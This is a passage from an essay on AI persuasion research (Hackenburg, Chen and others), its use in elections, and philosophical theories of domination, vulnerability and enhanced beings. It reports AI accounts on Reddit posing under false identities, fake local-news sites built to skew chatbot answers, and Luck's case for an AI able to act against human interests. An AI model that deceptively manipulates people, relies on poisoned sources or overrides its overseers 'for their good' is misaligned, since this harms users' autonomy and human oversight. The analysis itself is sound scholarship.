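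Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies had a much larger effect. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words and taken 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about the same length and speed, it lost 4.2 points and tied with the coached debaters, who were among the best in the world and had prepared extensively. It was still roughly twice as persuasive as a random layperson. Because length and speed were limited together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

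The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) objects that people may decide quite differently about larger gifts. That seems right, since giving away 20 pence of an unexpected pound costs very little.

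Most of the effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

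### Elections and campaign advertisements

Changing someone's vote appears to be harder. A few months before the 2024 American election, Lin and colleagues had AI models argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Nature*, 2025). According to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that the conversations averaged about six minutes and had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political advertisement.

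That comparison used results from earlier research on advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a more direct comparison in two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven AI models. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower college fees, a conversation with AI raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the AI models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video the researchers had tested in an earlier study.

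The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the AI, so part of the difference may come from the time people spent on the subject. This may not matter to a campaign that can get people to have the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison is a fairer test of whether people or the AI argue better, because both used the same medium.

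The size of the shift also depended on the AI model. In the second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. If that difference held in a real campaign, one side could gain an advantage just by using a more persuasive model, as sellers with stronger models did in Project Deal.

### Volume, accuracy or knowledge of the listener

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI's persuasive advantage comes from the amount of information it provides. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. Once the analysis controlled for the number of claims, there was no longer a clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

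In an earlier and larger study that pointed the same way, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues. They found that training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and instructing it on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the most effective instruction was to provide a lot of information.

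But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made 4.6 claims per conversation, up from about 3, but the slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Humans seem to persuade more per claim. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't tell whether each claim persuades on its own, whether a longer list is more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or whether listeners take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

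Chen and colleagues found stronger reason to doubt that providing more information is the best strategy for every model. The same instruction to provide information raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations with more sources and numbers were not noticeably more persuasive. Conversations that included a call to action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive, and those that challenged the listener's position were less so. These differences between conversations are only correlations, since a model may suggest a petition because the listener already seems to agree.

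Accuracy contributes little to persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with it. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that the partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Instructing a model to focus on facts can also make it less accurate. In the 2025 study, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was instructed to concentrate on facts and information, according to Investor.bg's *АІ ботовете са станали плашещо добри в политическата пропаганда*, a Bulgarian report of a Bloomberg column.

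The ability to predict other people was decisive in matching pennies and valuable to the agenda setter, but it seems to have mattered less here. Simon reports that adapting the arguments to each person's attitudes and demographic group made little difference in the 2025 study. But the study also found conversations 41–52% more effective than single messages. This may be because the AI could answer the objections people actually raised, which is also a kind of adaptation. It may also be because a conversation holds people's attention for longer.

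On this evidence, AI's lead over people comes mainly from speed and breadth of knowledge, two of the four parts of cognitive capacity. The experiments were less suited to showing an advantage in depth. A prosecutor planning an investigation or a salesman looking for the best place to put a change has to think several steps ahead, while these models mostly gave arguments to strangers in a single short conversation. The claim counts also don't distinguish new facts from new readings of facts people already knew, so they can't show how much of the effect is narrative control.

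In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on personal stories, shared values or listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and AI still led by 6.0 points.

### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Writers on AI disagree about whether "persuasion" includes manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) uses the word for both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because someone told to change another person's mind will probably mix the two. Other writers reserve the word for rational persuasion. Simon, for example, defines persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as avoiding that process by deceiving them.

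By Simon's definition, the prosecutor persuades the judge, even though she gains nothing from it, because he reports every result honestly and she knows exactly what he is doing. The fund salesman is harder to classify because his words, and the investor's ability to check them against the record, are the same whether or not he believes his story. If he believes it, he is offering her a reason, but if he knows that the manager never changed his methods, he is deceiving her.

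*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes manipulation from the point of view of the people manipulated, who feel "played" and can't make sense of their own motives if they look back on their decision. This test can miss successful manipulation, because someone who never notices a change in their thinking won't look back to examine it.

Both approaches depend on what the listener can do. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments received 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, or more than two a minute. They could question any claim but had no time to check most of them, and they were poor at spotting the false ones. An expert with an hour could have checked the same messages properly. So one person may be able to weigh reasons that another can only accept or ignore. If the gap in ability between a person and an AI were wide enough, the person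 might be unable to check the AI's reasons at all, even if the AI never lied.

Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch reports that they changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's users. The same model, GPT-4o, reached only about the 78th percentile in a similar OpenAI test, in which contractors rated its arguments. The two measures differ, so the false identities may not explain the gap. But Linch reasonably argues that laboratory experiments may underestimate what an unscrupulous user could achieve, because they have to follow ethical rules.

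### Outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs that AI was changing elections after the American midterms in November 2026 and found almost none. Such signs should be visible by now if AI persuades better than champion debaters. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Polls also underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas a late swing caused by Republican messages should have made polls overestimate them.

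This is good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a small one, because many other things can move an election or bias a poll. It also mostly concerns video, including advertisements made with AI, whereas the experiments found the large effects in conversation.

Text messages are closer to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day once campaigns load them with approved material. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one. He called himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel that someone was listening. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, paid $170,000 to a company that offers this service, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is disrupting the art of campaigning*.

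In one campaign that Tadepalli cites, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every million people contacted, that is 17,000 replies and 1,700 to 3,400 long conversations. Even if one in ten of those conversations changed a vote, which is probably an overestimate, the campaign would gain 170 to 340 votes, enough to decide a very close local race but not much else.

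Tadepalli and Simon both conclude that attention is the main obstacle. In the experiments, researchers paid volunteers to read long messages. Rand, who helped to run one of the experiments, agrees in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that getting people to engage with a chatbot at all is hard. AI makes arguments almost free to produce, but campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate that, with that expense included, persuading one voter costs $48–75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods.

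Foreign propagandists have also struggled to find an audience. In OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli notes that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations used much weaker models than today's, but a better model wouldn't by itself give an unknown account any readers.

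Linch also gives this record more weight than the experiments and rates current AI somewhere between the median person and the median professional at persuasion broadly defined, which includes building relationships, attracting attention and starting movements. A 14-minute conversation tests none of these. The two sets of evidence are fairly consistent. AI can out-argue nearly anyone who agrees to listen, but people can protect themselves by ignoring it, just as a player in matching pennies can by tossing a coin.

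A text bot may be useful to a campaign even if it persuades nobody. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that these bots also record what each voter wants, and that campaigns use the answers to shape later messages. People in the text-messaging industry disagree about whether the bots will transform campaigning or just annoy voters.

### Advisers that voters consult themselves

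Ignoring the AI doesn't protect people who have asked for its advice. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views or tell him how to vote, but could compare the candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots to research minor offices that get little news coverage. AI also reaches voters through search summaries. Hindustan Times reports that the American Association of Political Consultants, a trade body, found that at least 38% of voters had got election information from these summaries.

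This can affect votes even when nobody intends to persuade. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI shapes people's experience of the world, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces what a user already thinks. The user then becomes more confident without necessarily learning more. Schwartzstein and Sunderam similarly argue that stories have an advantage when they leave listeners close to their original beliefs.

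Chatbots also make mistakes. Hindustan Times describes a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, in which more than one in four chatbot answers to simple questions about the midterms were incorrect, incomplete or out of date. Marketplace reports that one chatbot invented a candidate in a Scottish election.

Campaigns have learned to influence chatbots' answers by changing the sources they draw on. Chatbots had so little information about an election for a transit board near Denver that some didn't treat it as a real race. One candidate got profiles on the election website Ballotpedia for himself and all his opponents, so that the site would list the race. This probably left voters better informed. But according to Hindustan Times, the cybersecurity firm VisionHeight also found dozens of apparently AI-generated websites posing as local newspapers, designed to make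 chatbots describe certain congressional candidates favourably.

Like the prosecutor, these candidates and websites try to control which facts reach the decision-maker, but the voter is in a weaker position than the judge. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, whereas the voter usually doesn't know who wrote the pages an AI's answer draws on. AI companies also don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models select sources, as Batista points out. Full disclosure would remove that information asymmetry, but few voters could work out from training records which side an answer favored.

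The companies that supply the models have the most direct control. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they could give one side of a contest an advantage by deciding which positions a model will argue for, even if both sides had equal access to it. OpenAI says it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral.

A small slant in AI summaries would be hard for outsiders to detect in election results. If the summaries reached 38% of voters and moved one in a hundred of those from one party to the other, 0.38% of voters would switch, and the gap between the parties would change by about 0.8 points. That shift could decide a close race, but it would not stand out because polls can miss by four points for other reasons.

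## Vulnerability and domination

A company whose AI summaries reach more than a third of voters might never slant one. Those voters would then lose nothing, but they would get fair summaries only because the company chooses to provide them. Philosophers discuss positions like this in terms of vulnerability, dependence, exploitation and domination, which often occur together but don't have to.

Vulnerability is exposure to harm that depends on what another agent does or fails to do. Goodin built a theory of responsibility on this idea in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985). The commentary *The Vulnerability Principle* stresses that Goodin means a relation between someone who could suffer a harm and an agent who can choose to cause or avert it. After a drought, for example, a farmer is vulnerable to the official who decides whether to send relief.

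Other writers use "vulnerability" for the bodily frailty that everyone shares. In *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability*, Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds try to reconcile this universal sense with the special exposure of particular people. They distinguish three sources of vulnerability: inherent vulnerability comes from the human condition, as with infancy or illness; situational vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as losing a job; and pathogenic vulnerability comes from a bad relationship or institution, including one meant to help. An adviser who left a client less able to judge things for herself would be a source of pathogenic vulnerability.

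Dependence means needing a particular agent for something that is hard to get elsewhere. Someone facing a mugger is vulnerable to him but doesn't depend on him for anything. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability, so it requires an act. Domination means being subject to someone else's uncontrolled capacity to interfere, whether or not they use it.

| | Vulnerability | Dependence | Exploitation | Domination |
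|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and trusted doctor | Yes | Yes, while ill | No | Not if she can refuse treatment, change doctors and complain |
| Borrower and predatory lender | Yes | If nobody else will lend | Yes | If the lender can change the terms at will |
| Ward and kind guardian who could do anything | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| User and AI adviser that always advises well | Yes | If she can't manage without it | No | Disputed |

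A person can be exploited without being dominated, as when a lender overcharges a borrower once, on fixed terms that a court will enforce. A guardian can also dominate a ward without ever exploiting her.

### Exploitation through limited foresight

People often forget the price of ink when they buy a printer. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed that firms will hide such costs, even in a competitive market, if enough customers fail to think ahead.

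In a hypothetical example, a hotel spends £100 a night on each room and £10 on each parking space, but charges guests £50 to park. Half the guests don't think about parking until they arrive, and then they pay the £50. The other half plan ahead and use a public car park, where they pay £10 and go to £5 worth of trouble. The hotel makes a £40 profit on parking from half its guests, an average of £20 per guest. Competition forces it to pass this profit on by cutting the room price to £80.

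| | Room | Parking | Trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted guest | £80 | £50 | – | £130 |
| Far-sighted guest | £80 | £10 | £5 | £95 |
| Any guest at a hotel that charges what things cost | £100 | £10 | – | £110 |

The hotel makes no profit. Short-sighted guests pay £20 more than they would at the honest hotel, far-sighted guests save £15, and the other £5 is wasted on the detour to the car park.

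The honest hotel could advertise its price of £110 and warn people about its rival's parking charge. But a guest who reads the warning does best by booking the rival's cheap room and using the public car park, for £95 in total, so the honest hotel would be paying to send customers to its rival. The rival won't warn anyone either, because it loses £40 on each guest who learns to plan ahead.

The practice needs enough short-sighted guests to subsidise the cheap rooms. If they make up a share s of all guests, a room costs 100 − 40s pounds and a far-sighted guest pays 115 − 40s pounds in total. This is less than £110 only if s is above one eighth.

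A short-sighted guest pays £(150 − 40s), where s is the share of guests who are short-sighted, so her bill rises as other guests become better at planning. If AI assistants cut that share from a half to a fifth, the remaining short-sighted guests would pay £142 instead of £130. Printing the parking price on the hotel's website would do little for guests who never think to look, but a law requiring hotels to include parking in the advertised price would end the practice.

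### Freedom as non-domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit has led the modern revival of republicanism, a tradition that goes back to the Roman contrast between a free person and a slave. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free in a choice to the extent that nobody else has an uncontrolled ability to interfere in it voluntarily. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only if the master stays kind.

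In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) argues that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by adding a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Agenda-setting can remove an option, and deception or manipulation can misrepresent one. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and moving house. Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection in these liberties when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

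With these definitions, one can argue that a cognitive gap may lead to domination even if nobody does anything wrong:

- The stronger side can foresee the weaker side's choices and steer them.
- The weaker side can't detect the steering or can't effectively contest it.
- An uncontrolled capacity to interfere is enough for domination.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this reasoning to a superintelligence that wishes humanity well. People would live like the pets of a kind owner, free to run about only because the owner lets them. Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify what they do, and the people affected must be able to stop them if the justification fails. Much of the writing on superintelligence assumes that it could defeat any attempt to stop it, and if so, people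 would not be free, however kind it was.

### Whether foresight is a power to interfere

Predicting a choice doesn't change it, so a woman who knows what her husband will order in a restaurant doesn't thereby have power over what he orders. To interfere, the stronger side also needs some means of influence, such as control over the options, a way of reaching the other person, or something that person needs. Honest argument isn't on Pettit's list of kinds of interference, because it leaves the options as they are and describes them accurately. Even a persuasive stranger has to get people's attention first, which political campaigns have found hard.

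An AI adviser can already influence its user, because she has asked it to choose and describe her options. The claim that a cognitive gap gives power to interfere is therefore much stronger for advisers than for strangers.

However, treating the mere capacity to interfere as domination may be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes Marilyn Friedman's objection that a gifted persuader has the capacity to talk gullible people out of their savings. If this capacity alone were domination, a state that wanted to reduce domination would have a reason to make people less persuasive. Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But then a wife who avoids her husband's interference by constantly flattering him would not be dominated, which is hard to accept.

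A better reply is to ask what the persuader can do without risking a penalty. Laws against fraud reduce his power over the gullible without making him less persuasive. They work less well when the victim can't tell he has been deceived, so the laws protect people best when the cognitive gap is small.

Pettit adds that an agent must know about its power to dominate. By this standard, a recommendation program dominates nobody if it shifts people's choices but is unaware of its power to do so, though the company that runs it may. Other theorists think domination doesn't need an agent. One of their examples is a warehouse where an algorithm sets workloads and cuts the hours of slow workers, who have no way to contest it.

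### Whether every possible crowd dominates everyone

The claim that capacity alone is enough for domination has attracted the most criticism. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, imagines a slave with three masters. No master can interfere with him single-handedly, but any two could do it together. All three are benevolent, so nobody interferes. Simpson argues that they still dominate him, because only their goodwill stops them from interfering, as with a single kind master. The slave would also be wise to keep all three happy, which Pettit treats as a sign of unfreedom.

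Almost everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. The state can protect individuals from such groups, but it will dominate its citizens unless they have the power to resist it. A people strong enough to resist the state could also overpower any individual. Simpson concludes that nobody can have republican freedom.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who could form a group don't yet have a group's abilities. Suppose a woman jogs through a park every evening, and two of her neighbours would each like to attack her but could succeed only together. They can't act unless each knows what the other wants and both know of a plan. In a healthy society, even asking is risky. By contrast, a black customer who entered a café full of white customers in the American South in the early 20th century could face a group that was ready to act. If each of them knew that the others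 would help to throw him out, they dominated him even if none of them did anything.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny raises an objection similar to Simpson's and does not accept this reply. According to Pettit, Kolodny answers that the neighbours' ignorance is hardly an external constraint on them, and that the truth will probably come out. Pettit accepts that the truth may come out, but says this only makes future domination likely.

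Pettit's position is consistent, but it makes the jogger's freedom depend on what her neighbours know about each other. A system that was good at predicting people could give the neighbours the knowledge they lack, by working out who would join an attack and suggesting when and where to meet. It could also help a government keep its opponents from finding one another. Cognitive superiority could therefore create groups that can dominate others, or break up groups that could resist domination, without making anyone physically stronger.

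In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), Kolodny calls the concern with domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, protection from invasion and opposition to social hierarchy. His own theory focuses on hierarchy. According to *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he does not object to inequalities of power if other features of the relationship, such as being easy to leave, temper them enough. He also holds that only individual human beings can be someone's superior or inferior. On this view, a user could not complain that an AI adviser ranks above her, though she might have a complaint against the people who control it.

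Equal ability would not guarantee freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Andreas Schmidt's example of two equally matched gunslingers in a lawless place, each of whom can kill the other at will. If an uncontrolled capacity to interfere with someone is enough for domination, the gunslingers dominate each other. Two rivals with equally good AI systems could be in the same position.

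### Relying on a better judge

Depending on someone else's judgement can also serve a person's own aims. Simpson illustrates Pettit's theory with a man who wants to drink less. The man gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks for it. The friend interferes with the man's choices but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms.

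An AI adviser could work in the same way if the user set the aims and the adviser found the means. The user would not necessarily have to understand its reasoning. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this by the authority's record, as patients do with a doctor whose explanations they cannot understand.

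However, the man with the cabinet can easily tell whether his friend has kept the promise, whereas the user, to judge the adviser, would have to know how well she would have done with different advice. Rost argues that a vastly superior agent could also anticipate and shape the measures by which people judge its record. So her control over the adviser may be real under bounded asymmetry but disappear under radical asymmetry, even though she gives the same instructions and can still cancel the service.

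A person who doesn't understand her adviser might be able to have somebody else control the adviser for her. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans disagree about who must have control. Some require the person herself to have it, directly or indirectly, while others accept control by people who share her cause or by suitable laws. On the more permissive view, a competent auditor could keep her free even if she didn't understand the adviser at all.

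In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) accepts that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people but questions whether this would be so bad. If Sparrow is right, Luck argues, we should also hope that there is no God, however good, because nobody could overthrow God. Luck then imagines a future humanity that becomes decadent and sets out to destroy every civilisation that might threaten its luxury. An AI that could never act against human interests would let this happen, and Luck prefers a future with an AI that could act against them and would prevent it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to stop them for the right reasons.

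The example shows that freedom from domination is not the only thing that matters. But Luck stipulates that the AI is right, and the people in the story could not check this. Luck, too, is not very confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. Luck also appeals to parents, who need some power over their children to care for them, but does not claim that adults are like children. Whether others may restrict less able adults for their own good is a separate question.

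Sparrow argues that building limits into the AI would help only if they made it unable to act against people's interests, since an AI that merely never wanted to would still have the power to do so. This fits Pettit's view that an inner restraint removes domination only if it makes the agent unable to interfere, as a phobia does. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and warns that making its motives permanent might also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

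### What the stronger side owes

Goodin argues that people have duties to anyone who is vulnerable to their choices, including strangers to whom they have promised nothing. They must prevent harm as well as avoid causing it. A cognitive advantage seems to extend these duties, because someone who can foresee more harms can avert more of them. For example, an engineer who notices that a bridge is about to fail has a duty to warn the people on it, but a passer-by who can't recognize the danger has no such duty.

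A more precise legal model is the fiduciary duty that trustees, lawyers and company directors owe to the people they act for. A fiduciary must act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest, and make no unauthorised profit from the position. In the English case *Boardman v Phipps* (1966), a solicitor to a family trust used what he had learned in that role to buy shares in a company in which the trust already held shares. The trust also made a large profit, and the judges accepted that he had been honest, but the House of Lords still made him give up his own profit, less an allowance for his work.

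This strictness is useful when the client is the weaker reasoner. She may be unable to judge whether the advice was bad, but she only has to prove that her adviser made a profit without permission. A fiduciary rule could similarly forbid companies from taking commission on products their AI advisers recommend. In the hotel example, an adviser that earned a share of the parking charge would have a reason not to warn the guest about it.

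Rost describes Evan Fox-Decent's extension of this model to government, in which the state's authority comes from its duty to act for its people. The people need not have chosen this arrangement, but it must be revocable. Rost considers this the most promising framework for giving a superintelligence a limited role in government, but the people would still need enough understanding and power to revoke that role.

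Republicans do not consider a duty enough, because the stronger side may ignore it. In a passage Simpson quotes, Pettit points out that someone who believes interference is wrong may still interfere, out of weakness or malice. The kind guardian may have a strong sense of duty, but the ward's freedom depends on the guardian continuing to act on it. If a court can remove the guardian, the duty becomes an external check, provided somebody notices a breach and can bring the case. Courts can trace a secret commission through bank records. They would find it much harder to prove disloyalty by an adviser that took no money and gave plausible reasons for everything it recommended, especially if nobody else could work out what better advice would have been.

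## Human enhancement and equal rights

A ward usually has a guardian because a court has found that she can't manage her own affairs. Most people accept this if the alternative is that a swindler takes her house. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether people of ordinary ability could end up in her position if most of their neighbours became much more intelligent. Hanson (2009), in *Future Incompetence*, quotes the main steps of his argument, which go roughly as follows:

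1. A society may restrict the liberties of people who are incompetent to run their own lives, in order to protect them.
2. Competence depends on how demanding a person's surroundings are, and the majority arranges those surroundings to suit itself.
3. A cognitively enhanced majority could arrange a society too demanding for people of ordinary ability.
4. People of ordinary ability have no right that would rule out such an arrangement.
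5. The enhanced majority could therefore justly restrict the liberties of everyone else, for their own protection.

Wikler's example for the second premise is a person with a mild intellectual disability who copes well on certain farms but becomes incompetent after moving to the city, although the person has not changed. He asks whether enhanced people would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, and answers "In a word: yes".

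Suppose cognitively enhanced lenders and borrowers start using loans whose interest rate depends on two hundred market conditions, because both sides can understand these loans and get better terms from them. An ordinary adult would understand such a loan no better than someone with a severe intellectual disability understands a mortgage today. If a guardian may stop the disabled person from signing a mortgage, it is hard to explain why nobody may stop the ordinary adult from signing one of these loans.

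### Whether the line for competence moves

In *Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future*, Gentzel (2023) replies that classical liberalism allows competent people to restrict incompetent people for their own good, but doesn't allow enhanced people to restrict those of normal ability. Gentzel accepts Wikler's first premise but denies that it would ever apply to ordinary people. The reply works only if the threshold for competence stays the same while society becomes harder to live in.

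John Rawls's theory of equality offers a reason for a fixed threshold. People differ in every ability that might earn them equal treatment, so Rawls based equality on what he called a range property. Zuolo (2019), in *Misadventures of Sentience*, quotes his illustration that every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close it is to the edge. Rawls's range property is being a moral person, which takes a minimum capacity for a sense of justice and for forming a view of what is worth pursuing. He thought the overwhelming majority of people had it. If civil liberties depend on this property, enhancement that raises a person's capacities further above the minimum doesn't entitle her to greater liberties.

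Critics object that any threshold is arbitrary, that it excludes those just below it, and that differences above it should count too. The last objection matters most here, because if reasoning ability is valuable enough to give someone rights, more of it would seem to give them more rights. Andersson, in *Distributive justice, social cooperation, and the basis of equality*, answers that Rawls was writing only about distributive justice, meaning the fair terms of cooperation in a common enterprise. On this account, equal standing depends on being able to take part, which mainly requires understanding agreed rules and being motivated to keep them. Andersson adds that differences above this level depend on luck and so shouldn't affect anyone's standing.

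Wikler could reply to this defence that enhanced people might cooperate in ways that others couldn't join. According to Sparrow's *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), the philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that enhanced people would have a legitimate interest in excluding people whose participation would only frustrate a project. If equality depends on being able to cooperate, the ability it requires may rise as cooperation becomes harder. Andersson could reply that a person can understand and obey a law against fraud without being able to follow a complicated loan. That seems right, and it protects that person's equal standing under the law, but it doesn't show that she should be free to sign the loan.

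Ian Carter gives a different reason to ignore differences above the threshold. In *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (Carter, 2011), he argues that respecting people means treating them as "opaque" and attending only to their outward features as agents. A government that did this would not rate its citizens' mental abilities, whether they differed by five IQ points or fifty. In *Basic Equality Revisited* (Carter, 2021), he adds that political status should depend on the range property and not directly on the varying abilities beneath it. Officials would still have to assess people's abilities to decide who reaches the threshold, so opacity can't determine where the threshold should be, but it does explain why they should stop assessing anyone who has passed it.

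Existing law also suggests a narrower conclusion than Wikler's. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales, capacity is assessed separately for each decision. Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable help has failed, and an unwise choice alone does not prove incapacity. By this standard, an ordinary person in an enhanced society might need a guardian's consent for certain loans, but she would keep her freedom to speak, marry and choose where to live. These restrictions could still become extensive if most everyday decisions became as complicated as those loans.

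Bognar (2025), in *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement*, is more confident that equal rights would last. He imagines a liberal state where safe genetic enhancements are available to everyone, but many people refuse them because they distrust governments, companies and scientists. Over time their descendants fall behind in health, intelligence and income. Bognar argues that these descendants could keep equal rights, much as people with very different health do today, and that the state shouldn't treat their refusal as a sign of incompetence. But he makes this conditional on their still being able to take part in social and political life, an ability Wikler expects them to lose.

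### A duty to keep society usable

Someone in a wheelchair can't enter a building that has only stairs, but a ramp solves the problem without changing her. Many countries require employers and shops to make such reasonable adjustments. A similar duty toward unenhanced people would undermine Wikler's fourth premise. If an enhanced majority makes ordinary contracts too complicated for others to read, it has caused the incompetence it then offers to protect them from. It could instead provide a plain version of every essential contract, a sensible default pension and a tax office that explains its forms. Enhanced people could still use the complicated versions among themselves. An AI adviser might also make these systems accessible, although its user would then depend on it.

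The duty would be much stronger for the things people need to live independently than for access to every job or project. A plain loan contract is a small burden on the majority, but a hospital might save many lives with procedures that only enhanced staff could carry out, and it would be wrong to give these up so that everyone could work there.

Wikler asks whether his conclusion seems wrong only because the shoes "would be on our feet", meaning that people of ordinary ability would be the ones affected. If they would be entitled to a society they could manage, people with intellectual disabilities seem entitled to one now, yet many who find his conclusion outrageous have never objected to how society is arranged now.

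### Whether enhanced people would count for more

Wikler's argument is paternalistic, so everyone's interests still count equally under it. Ordinary people would be worse off if greatly enhanced people had a higher moral status, because it would then sometimes be permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake. Buchanan doubts that enhancement could create a higher moral status. He thinks moral status depends on whether someone can reason practically and take part in holding others accountable, and that being better at these things makes no difference above a threshold. People already differ widely in these abilities, and no one concludes that the cleverest matter most.

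Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, replies that this equality may hold only within the ordinary human range. A language school puts students with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves up to the advanced one. Personhood could work the same way, with another threshold far above it. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and there is no known limit to how far practical reasoning can improve. Agar infers that a fourth level of moral status probably exists. He suggests that people can't describe it because anyone who understood the reasoning it requires would already have reached it.

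McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, imagines "supra-persons" who exceed people by more than people exceed the highest animals. If killing one innocent person is permissible only when it prevents the murder of about 1,000 others, McMahan finds it plausible that saving 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify it, while sacrificing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people. He suspects Buchanan is right that merely having more of the existing abilities would not raise anyone's moral status, but thinks new abilities might, such as experiencing another person's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. McMahan concedes that these speculations prove nothing, but finds it suspiciously convenient for humans to have the highest moral status.

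People perform painful and lethal experiments on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases, and would not give a monkey an expensive Parkinson's treatment before every human patient had received it. Agar concludes that beings of higher status might be justified in treating people the same way, even if those beings behaved perfectly. People would then have no complaint about their treatment, only about the earlier decision to create these beings, which Agar considers wrong.

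His inference from three levels to a fourth is weak. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can give reasons and answer for what they do. More intelligence might bring a third difference as important as these, but the first two don't show that it would. Gray even argues that radically enhanced beings would have a lower status than ordinary people.

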